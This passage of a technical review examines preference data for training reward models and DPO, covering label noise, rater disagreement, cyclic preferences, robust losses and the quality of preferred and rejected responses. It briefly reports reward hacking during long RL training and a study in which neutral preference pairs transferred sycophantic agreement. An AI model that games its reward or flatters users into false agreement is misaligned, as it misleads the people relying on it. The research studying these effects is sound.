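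Training judges on the new criterion improved the policy. The policy averaged 61.7 with a 14-billion-parameter judge rewarded only for correct verdicts with sound rationales, compared with 59.4 with a judge rewarded for any correct verdict.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Measure of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward | 0.75 |
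| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tasks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Labels for DPO | Human votes | Up to 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Gold reward | Below 0.4 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The correlations for Wen and Shang are Spearman and the others Pearson, but that difference is too small to explain the spread.

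Part of it is statistical. A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ from each other. If accuracy has a correlation $r$ with the outcome in a varied group, then in a group whose accuracies spread only a fraction $u$ as widely, the correlation is about

$$\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $u = 0.25$, the correlation falls to 0.40. Malik and colleagues included 113 reward models with a wide range of scores, while Lai and colleagues' judges all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Accuracy can help reject bad reward models even when it barely helps in choosing among good ones.

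The correlation between accuracy and policy quality also depends on the optimisation method. With the same ten reward models, Wen and colleagues found a higher correlation for best-of-n sampling than for PPO. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores and usually stays nearer the starting policy, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores and moves far enough for rare errors to become common.

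Studies also measure the policy at different points in training. Razin and colleagues' correlations come from the first pass through the prompts, when the speed of improvement matters most and reward hacking has hardly begun. Lai and colleagues trained long enough to see a collapse. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline and gives policies that improve slowly time to catch up. This may be one reason their results level off.

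Wen and colleagues found little advantage in validating reward models with on-policy responses, whereas Razin and colleagues found that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on other responses could select the wrong one. The results probably differ because the two teams made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues trained ten models on the same pairs with different amounts of noise, so a model that was better on one source of responses was probably better on others. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training pairs, which raised accuracy on one kind of response while lowering it on the other. Reward models that developers download from different places are more like those of Razin and colleagues.

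Different tastes among raters cannot explain all the weak correlations, because Shang and colleagues used the same gold reward to judge both the pairs and the policies. Such differences can still matter in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.9% accuracy in any subject area. Scores on this benchmark tracked the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO more closely than scores on earlier personalisation benchmarks did. Ma and colleagues judged those results by the same kind of user-specific criteria they had used to build the pairs, which partly explains the closer match.

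## Label errors, divided raters and inconsistent preferences

Accuracy on held-out pairs counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the recorded label, but sometimes the label is wrong. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The preferred response suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling the victim's locker with dog mess. The label doesn't show why the rater made this choice. The rater may have misread the preferred response and would change the label on a second look, or may have read both carefully and thought humiliation worse than theft, while other raters would disagree.

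### Three problems that share the name "noise"

Raters would retract some of their labels. The easy case is a slip, such as clicking on "Lyon" instead of "Paris" as the capital of France. A harder case is a pair of equally good answers, such as "Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" (an example from Devine, 2024, *Are You Sure?*). A rater who has to pick one of these may well pick the other a week later.

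Raters can also disagree with each other even when each one is consistent. Suppose two answers contain the same facts, but only one presents them in a table. Some people will always choose the table and others will always avoid it, and none of them is making a mistake.

Raters' preferences can be impossible to reduce to one score per response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and reply A explains the benefit rules, B offers sympathy and C lists steps to take this week. From best to worst, one rater ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match all three majority preferences.

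| Problem | Effect of more pairs | Effect of more raters per pair | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the rater would retract | Random errors average out | A majority vote removes many errors | Asking the same rater again |
| Divided raters | None | Measures the split without removing it | Knowing who the rater is |
| No single score fits | None | Measures the misfit without removing it | A model that scores pairs, not single responses |

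If each rater errs independently on 20% of clear-cut pairs, a majority vote of three raters is wrong on 10.4% of them and a majority vote of five on 5.8%. When people's preferences on a pair are divided 60 to 40, adding raters only brings the votes closer to that split.

### What wrong labels do to a validation score

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of validation labels that are wrong, with the errors falling at random. The model gets credit when it is right about a correctly labelled pair, and also when it is wrong about a mislabelled one:

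$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

When 20% of the labels are wrong ($e = 0.2$), models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 74% and 68%, and a perfect model scores 80%. The models keep the same order, but the gap between them shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, from 10 points to 6. Telling the two models apart on a shared set of pairs then takes about 2.8 times as many pairs ($1/0.6^2$).

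A developer who knows $e$ can reverse the formula to calculate true accuracy from measured accuracy. A measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 83% if 20% of labels are wrong and 90% if 25% are wrong, so a small error in $e$ changes the result noticeably.

Disagreement among raters lowers the score in the same way label errors do, and this causes the accuracy ceiling described earlier. A validation set with one label per pair doesn't show whether 20% of raters preferred the other response or 20% of the labels are wrong.

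Measured accuracy reliably shows which of two models is better only if the label errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the worse response is longer and the raters wrongly chose it. Model A ranks those 20 pairs correctly and 70 of the other 80, for a true accuracy of 90%. Model B ranks the longer response higher in all 20 and gets the other 80 right, for a true accuracy of 80%. A scores 70% against the labels, and B scores 100%.

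### How often raters agree

The most direct way to find labels that a rater would retract is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response both times in 68.0% of the comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of those where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

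If a rater has a fixed preference and each answer independently departs from it with probability $e$, two answers agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. An agreement rate of 68.0% then implies $e = 0.2$, the value in the example above. The same calculation gives about 15% for strong preferences and about 29% for slight ones. These estimates are rough because the margin of error on the overall rate is over ten points with 75 comparisons, and because the scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

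Between different labellers, disagreement is usually between a fifth and two fifths. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published rates:

| Dataset | Labeller | Disagreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | People | 19–37% |
| MT-Bench | Language models | 15–34% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 22–36% |
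| TL;DR | Language models | 22% |
| TL;DR | Reward models | 21–27% |
| HH-RLHF | Language models | about 30% |
| SHP | Reward model | 26% |
| WebGPT | Reward model | 35% |

Gao and colleagues call these disagreement rates "noise rates", which probably overstates how often each labeller is wrong, because the reference labels contain errors too. If the labeller and the reference label err independently at the same rate, 30% disagreement means that each is wrong about 18% of the time. Some of the disagreement will also reflect real differences in taste.

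*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement near 80% between people on 300 samples and above 90% between language models. Two models that learned from similar text can agree because they share a bias, so the higher figure does not show that the models are better judges.

Agreement also varies from pair to pair. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters judged 23 pairs, most of them chosen because language model judges had disagreed about them, and agreement on single pairs ranged from 40% to 100%. Because of how the pairs were chosen, this range is not an estimate for ordinary data, but it shows that an average can hide large differences between pairs. Many open datasets cannot be used to identify pairs that divide raters, in some cases because each rater saw a different set of responses, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*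 (2025) notes.

Errors by inconsistent raters do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors in both directions would have moved the averages much less. The original verdicts were not necessarily wrong, since the removed raters may also have held different views about harm.

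### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Wen and colleagues flipped labels to produce reward models of different accuracy. Gao and colleagues also flipped labels, but to study the effect on a policy trained with DPO. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters, grouped them into four pairs, and labelled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then corrupted the labels in one of three ways: flipping them at random, flipping them more often when the two rewards were closer, or adding random error to the rewards before comparing them.

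The kind of corruption made no significant difference at a given error rate. Adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were random.

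The steepening probably occurs because flips at rate $e$ leave a share $1-2e$ of the average push toward the better response. The first ten percentage points of errors remove a fifth of that push, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that remains. By the same reasoning, more data can make up for random errors, but the amount needed rises quickly with the error rate. Matching the precision of a clean dataset takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

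Flipped labels did different amounts of damage in other experiments. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L on a planning dataset fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and measured win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5% over the same range of flips. The difference in opponents explains part of the contrast, because a policy that wins most of its comparisons can get worse without losing many more. Measuring the falls in log-odds largely corrects for this, and the second is still about twice the first.

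Flipped labels in the training data can also lower held-out accuracy. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy on HH-RLHF fell from 63.6% to 55.2% when 40% of labels were flipped. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, however, flipping 30% of labels lowered accuracy on clean test pairs only from 66.7% to 65.3%, although the win rate dropped by more than 15 points.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

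Suppose a developer believes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training labels is wrong. The simplest change to DPO, usually called conservative DPO or cDPO, charges each pair partly for the opposite label. With $m$ as the margin, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Label smoothing in cDPO keeps the margin on any one pair from growing without limit, but it does not correct for flipped labels. If everyone agrees on the pairs but 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO's expected loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, which predicts 80% agreement. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO's expected loss is lowest at a margin of 0.75, which predicts 68%. This is further from the true 100% because the smoothing lowers a prediction that the flips have already lowered.

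Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the second term instead and rescales:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over label flips at rate $\varepsilon$, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. The correction works only on average and needs the right $\varepsilon$. The loss also has no lower limit on a single pair, since the subtracted term keeps growing with the margin, so a model that can memorise individual labels can keep lowering the loss by doing so. Both corrections also exist for reward models, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) includes them as baselines in tests with up to 40% of labels flipped.

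Neither loss tries to find out which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted method, RW-DPO, gives every pair its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the policy's predicted probability of the recorded preference, the method models the chance of seeing that label as

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A pair weight $w$ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 treats the label as reversed. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the pair weights and updating the policy. A penalty on low weights keeps $w$ at exactly 1 when the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly.

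Suppose margins typically vary by about 0.5 and the policy gives one recorded preference a margin of −1. DPO would push on this pair with a strength of 0.73, more than on most others. With Luo and colleagues' language-model settings, the weight settles at about 0.64 and the push drops to 0.12. No weight can fall much below 0.54 at those settings, so the method reduces the influence of suspicious labels but never reverses them.

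Luo and colleagues first tested the losses in simulations, where they knew the true preferences. The preferences depended on a list of numbers, and the error is the distance between the estimated and true lists, divided by the length of the true one:

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.445 | 0.178 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.303 | 0.285 |
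| 40% | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.612 |

On clean labels, rDPO did worst because it had to be run on the assumption that some labels were wrong. RW-DPO lost little on clean labels and roughly halved DPO's error when 20% of labels were flipped.

Almost none of this improvement would show up in ranking accuracy, because ranking depends only on the direction of the estimated preferences, and random flips shrank the estimates without changing their direction. The average error in direction was 0.383 for both DPO and rDPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO, so the robust losses mainly corrected the model's confidence. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the responses, they did change the direction of DPO's estimate, and RW-DPO reduced the error in direction from 0.591 to 0.566.

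The language model results are harder to interpret. The table includes PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. Accuracy is measured on held-out pairs with clean labels.

| Loss | Win rate, 10% flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Held-out accuracy, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 43.9% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
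| DPO | 45.9% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the worst policy. This may be because the two best methods reduced the influence of pairs that were hard for the policy to rank, including many with correct labels. RW-DPO lowered the weights of 30% of the flipped pairs but also of 11% to 13% of the clean ones. Reducing the influence of hard pairs would lower accuracy on similar test pairs without necessarily making the policy's responses worse.

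It is also doubtful that the higher win rates came from finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO was no better than chance at choosing flipped pairs to correct, yet its policies were as good as RW-DPO's. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues had not flipped any labels, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. Either UltraFeedback already contains labels worth discounting, or the reweighting helps for a reason unrelated to label errors, such as changing how far the policy moves.

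No loss can reliably detect a flipped label from that label alone when raters are closely divided. Suppose a method knows the true split among raters on a pair and has to decide from one label whether somebody flipped it, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that its error rate is at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the log-odds of the true preference. This bound equals the minority's share of raters, so the method can be right 95% of the time on a 95-to-5 pair but at most 60% of the time on a 60-to-40 pair. Only further labels on the same pair would help, because a flipped label looks just like an ordinary vote from the minority.

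### Raters who want different things

The most detailed evidence on divided raters comes from votes on Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of user choice to 115,396 comparisons. The weight on each feature, such as accuracy (as scored by a language model), length or formatting, can differ between users.

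Accuracy mattered most on average. Other things equal, a typical user would pick a response scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases. But an estimated 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. The user at the 75th percentile weighed it 1.6 times as heavily as the average.

Users disagreed more about style. A typical user prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer no table, and 46% dislike emoji. Users disagreed less about length. A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, and only 9% of users prefer shorter responses.

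By these estimates, a model that uses a single ranking for all users can predict about 52% of votes correctly on pairs that differ only in whether they contain emoji, while a model that knew each user's taste could predict about 67%. More votes from the general public would not close that gap, because they would only make the 52% estimate more precise.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated the benefit of knowing the user when choosing among responses from ten models. Choosing based on the prompt alone beat always using the best single model 54% of the time, and adding the user's tastes raised this to 65%. Forty simulated votes from a user captured 58% of the additional benefit. Repeated labels from the same person therefore help with divided raters, but most preference datasets don't identify which labels came from the same person.

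Even this study does not fully separate disagreement between users from inconsistency within each user. It treats every vote as independent, so the spread in tastes may include users who want a table one day and not the next. The simulated gains assume that each user's tastes stay fixed, and they would be smaller if much of the spread came from users changing their minds.

### Triangle-curl

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so around any three responses they must cancel. If $f(A,B)$ is the log-odds that raters prefer A to B, then

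$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0$$

Wills and colleagues measure how far real preferences depart from this equation. They call its left-hand side the curl of the three responses. The triangle-curl is the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

In the example of the lost job, each response beats the next with two votes out of three, which is a log-odds of 0.69. The curl is three times that, or 2.08. By symmetry, the DPO loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of 0.693. A model that could fit a separate probability to each pair could reach 0.637.

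Cyclic preferences also limit ranking accuracy. A strict order such as A, B, C can agree with the majority on at most two of the three pairs, so it matches at most 56% of individual votes. A model that judges each pair separately can reach 67%. If a model instead scores each response, training it to the lowest possible loss produces ties, and its accuracy is only 50% when ties get half credit.

Preferences need not go in a circle to break the rule. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model then requires 69% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is 90%, perhaps because two small improvements only become obvious together, the curl is

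$$0.405 + 0.405 - 2.197 \approx -1.39$$

Fitting the scores by least squares on the log-odds spreads this misfit equally over the three pairs and gives predictions of 70%, 70% and 85%. All three percentages are wrong, although the scores still rank every pair correctly. A model can therefore reach the accuracy ceiling on data that its scores do not fit, and validation accuracy won't reveal the problem.

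Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can remove error caused by limited capacity but not error caused by triangle-curl. Collecting more labels does not remove the triangle-curl error either. They leave a practical method for estimating this error from data to future work, so its size in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback is not yet known.

A different kind of model can represent such preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version the list has two entries, $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

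$$v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}$$

If the second entry of every response's vector is fixed at 1, the comparison reduces to the difference between two scores. If both entries can vary, each response is a vector in a plane, and three vectors of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart beat one another in a cycle: the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

Zhang and colleagues built a test set of circular preferences, on which their model was nearly perfect and a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. Their model also scored higher on RewardBench, but that is weaker evidence about circular preferences, because the model's extra flexibility could have raised its score for other reasons.

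Training a policy on circular preferences also requires a new objective, because no response is best. Zhang and colleagues describe one proposal, which is to treat training as a game and look for a policy that does well against any opponent. For the user who lost a job, that policy would write each of the three replies a third of the time.

### Length and other surface cues

Labels can be stable and shared by most raters and still teach a model the wrong lesson. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that winners average 956 characters and losers 940, a difference under 2%. They then gave reward models simple measurements of each response alongside its text. For the best of their ten models, accuracy on test pairs changed as follows:

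| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and a refusal indicator | 74% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% |
| Text and a toxicity score | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

The average difference in length is small, but the differences within pairs are evidently larger and help to predict the label. The 11-point gain from four crude measurements also shows how much a model can improve its ranking without judging content any better. Raters of harmlessness are arguably meant to take toxicity into account, but length is only loosely connected with quality.

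Fradkin and colleagues found that most users like longer responses even when accuracy is equal, so a preference for length isn't simply an error to remove. A developer can check how far a model relies on length by splitting the validation pairs by whether the longer response won. Suppose the longer response won in 60% of pairs, and a model ranks 80% of those pairs correctly but only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 68%, but it does no better than chance when the shorter response won.

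Label errors tied to length can also be more harmful than random ones, because more data reinforces the wrong rule. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests this by flipping HH-RLHF labels according to length, so that shorter responses tend to win. Its method, GAPO, kept higher accuracy than other robust losses under both these flips and random ones.

### Asking again

The most obvious remedy for labels that a rater would retract is to collect each label more than once. Devine had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. GPT-4 ranked each set five times, and Devine changed only the order of the responses and of the explanations it had to write. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses ranked first all five times, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked responses ranked last all five times.

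Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst response to each prompt, keeping either all the prompts or those with the most consistent rankings. The method was ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The scores are averages over six languages on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo marks responses out of 10:

| Training prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.42 |
| All 2,714 | 7.71 |
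| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 |

Training on a randomly chosen half of the prompts gave lower scores in every language than training on the most consistently ranked half, so the choice of prompts mattered, not just their number. But the differences are small, and a model from the GPT-4 family both ranked the data and graded the results. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, models trained on the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25% of prompts scored 66.2, 60.2 and 66.9. The drop at 50% suggests that scores vary a lot by chance between training runs. Consistent rankings also tend to come from responses that differ more in quality, so the benefit may not come from better labels alone.

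Repeating a comparison cannot expose an error that the labeller makes every time. A judge that always favours longer responses will pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass too. They recommend comparing how different groups of raters use the same criterion, or asking raters how they understood it.

A cheaper approach is to change labels using a model. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that disagreed with its reward model's ranking, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. DPO policies trained on the modified datasets improved more over the starting model than policies trained on the original datasets. The study concludes that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. Removing contradictions may also have made the data easier to learn, whether or not the new labels were correct.

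Changing validation labels in this way is riskier. If a developer flips every label that a reward model contradicts, that model's accuracy on the set becomes 100%, and any model with similar biases also scores higher. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead tested models only on pairs that raters had called "much better". This removes the least reliable labels without using a model, but it also removes the close calls, so the accuracy is not comparable with accuracy on all pairs.

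## Which responses are compared

Good training data requires more than correct labels, because each label records only which of two responses is better. A correctly labelled pair of bad responses teaches a model to prefer the less bad one. Whether that helps depends on how good the model already is, how the two responses differ, which model or person wrote them, and how often each comparison appears in the dataset.

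### The optimum for a given set of pairs

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out how the responses determine what DPO learns. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the frequency of response $y$ among the winners and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ its frequency among the losers. If the dataset draws winners and losers independently, $y$ beats $y'$ with frequency $\pi_w(y\mid x)\,\pi_l(y'\mid x)$, and $y'$ beats $y$ with frequency $\pi_w(y'\mid x)\,\pi_l(y\mid x)$. The expected DPO loss is lowest when each margin equals the log of the ratio between these two frequencies. The best policy is therefore

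$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This result does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it does assume that the policy can represent any distribution.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the winners limits what DPO can achieve. If beta is 1 and the losers come from the reference model, the best policy simply reproduces the winners. At the smaller values of beta that developers normally use, however, the same formula permits a policy much better than its winners:

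| | Excellent responses | Fair responses | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and losers | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Winners | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Best policy, beta 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Best policy, beta 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |

Excellent responses are five times as common among the winners as among the losers, and a beta of 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power. The best policy therefore almost always writes an excellent response, even though the average winner is only of fair quality.

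The dataset must still contain some excellent responses. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO gives no direct training signal on a response missing from the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for an idealised model, but in their experiment with a language model, one DPO step on a single pair also made a lightly reworded version of the preferred response more likely. The probability of an unrelated response hardly changed.

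Kim and colleagues also show that the effect of training on a response depends on which responses it is compared with. In their idealised setting, a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model predicts. The prediction is 50% at the start of training, so a good answer compared mostly with excellent ones becomes less likely, and a mediocre answer compared mostly with terrible ones becomes more likely.

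### Varying the winner and the loser separately

To test their theory, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model from the Tülu 3 project. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset, and collected five responses to each. A Skywork reward model graded the responses from best to worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs:

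| Winner / loser | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, raising the preferred response's quality from low to best added 10.7 points to the win rate, while lowering the rejected response's quality from high to worst added 2.9. Pan and colleagues say the quality of the rejected response had no consistent effect, but on UltraFeedback the win rate rose slightly with each drop in the rejected response's grade.

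A better winner also widens the gap to a fixed loser, so this experiment does not separate the two. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback in which they controlled the winner's average reward score and its average lead over the loser:

| Winner's score | Lead over the loser | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
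| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Win rates were always higher when the winner's score was higher. Raising that score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points to the win rate, with the gap between the winner's and loser's scores almost constant at about 3.5. Widening the gap while keeping the same winners added only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

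Much of this gain probably came from imitating the winning responses. When Pan and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback winners and ignored the losers, the win rate reached 35.8%, almost as high as with DPO. A version of DPO that kept those winners but sampled the losers from the current policy reached 37.6%.

They explain the similarity with an approximation for small beta, in which DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half. The gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the losers' contributions nearly cancel. This leaves the push toward the winners and a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

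Held-out accuracy does not measure how good the preferred responses are. A policy trained on pairs that compare a low-quality response with the worst one can rank new pairs of the same kind perfectly, because the test set contains no response better than "low".

### Learning from weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* puts the emphasis on contrast instead. It proposes that a model can learn from responses no better than its own, as long as the winners are better than the losers in some informative way. In the simplest test, "quality" meant the number of bold section headings in a response. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with two or three headings:

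| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model toward writing three headings. DPO, trained on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, kept adding headings until nearly every word was one, because nothing in the pairs set a limit. Such a model would presumably still rank new pairs of this kind correctly, so a developer could not tell from held-out accuracy that it had overshot.

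The researchers then tried a realistic version, starting from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects responses from strong models and has GPT-4o score them. The replacement took every winner from Qwen 2.5 3B and every loser from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge at all. These are average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
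| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to improve, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 45.8. Labelling by model size worked surprisingly well. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and replacing them with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than before.

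The theoretical argument uses a much simpler model, a classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones. Suppose two teachers classify 70% and 60% of inputs correctly. When scaled to length one, their parameter vectors have components of 0.59 and 0.31 along the ideal direction. Training a student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one moves it along the difference between these vectors, which has a component of 0.28 along the ideal direction. That component is the same even if the student is already more accurate than both teachers.

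The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's errors when there are many parameters. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of teacher pairs with random errors can improve a student that is 80% accurate. Language models' errors are less random. An error that both teachers make cancels out in the difference, but training reinforces an error that only the better teacher makes.

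*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes what looks like such a case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The training data was neutral in this respect, yet a model trained on pairs with winners from Qwen3-32B and losers from Qwen3-0.6B scored 38.1 for sycophantic agreement. Swapping winners and losers lowered the score to 0.6. Held-out pairs from the same two models would be just as neutral, so ranking them would not test for sycophancy.

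### How much contrast is enough

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* varied the quality gap between winning and losing responses by using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better winning responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as those of the model being trained.

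Two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. Training lowered the likelihood of both responses in a pair. The researchers suspect that this did harm because even the rejected responses were much better than what the model usually wrote, so DPO was making good behaviour less likely. As in other cases of likelihood displacement, accuracy on held-out pairs could still rise in such a run.

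*Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a lack of contrast, with a judge having trouble producing useful pairs because the models writing the responses were all too good. Its developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse, which gave much better results than the preference data for the previous OLMo model. Adding pairs labelled by model size brought further gains on different tasks.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues the opposite, that pairs are more informative when the rejected response is better, because DPO gives little weight to a pair once its margin is large, and a large difference in quality leads to a large margin. This reasoning describes later training better than the start, when all pairs have the same weight. A pair with a large difference in quality therefore contributes at first, though it may stop contributing early in training.

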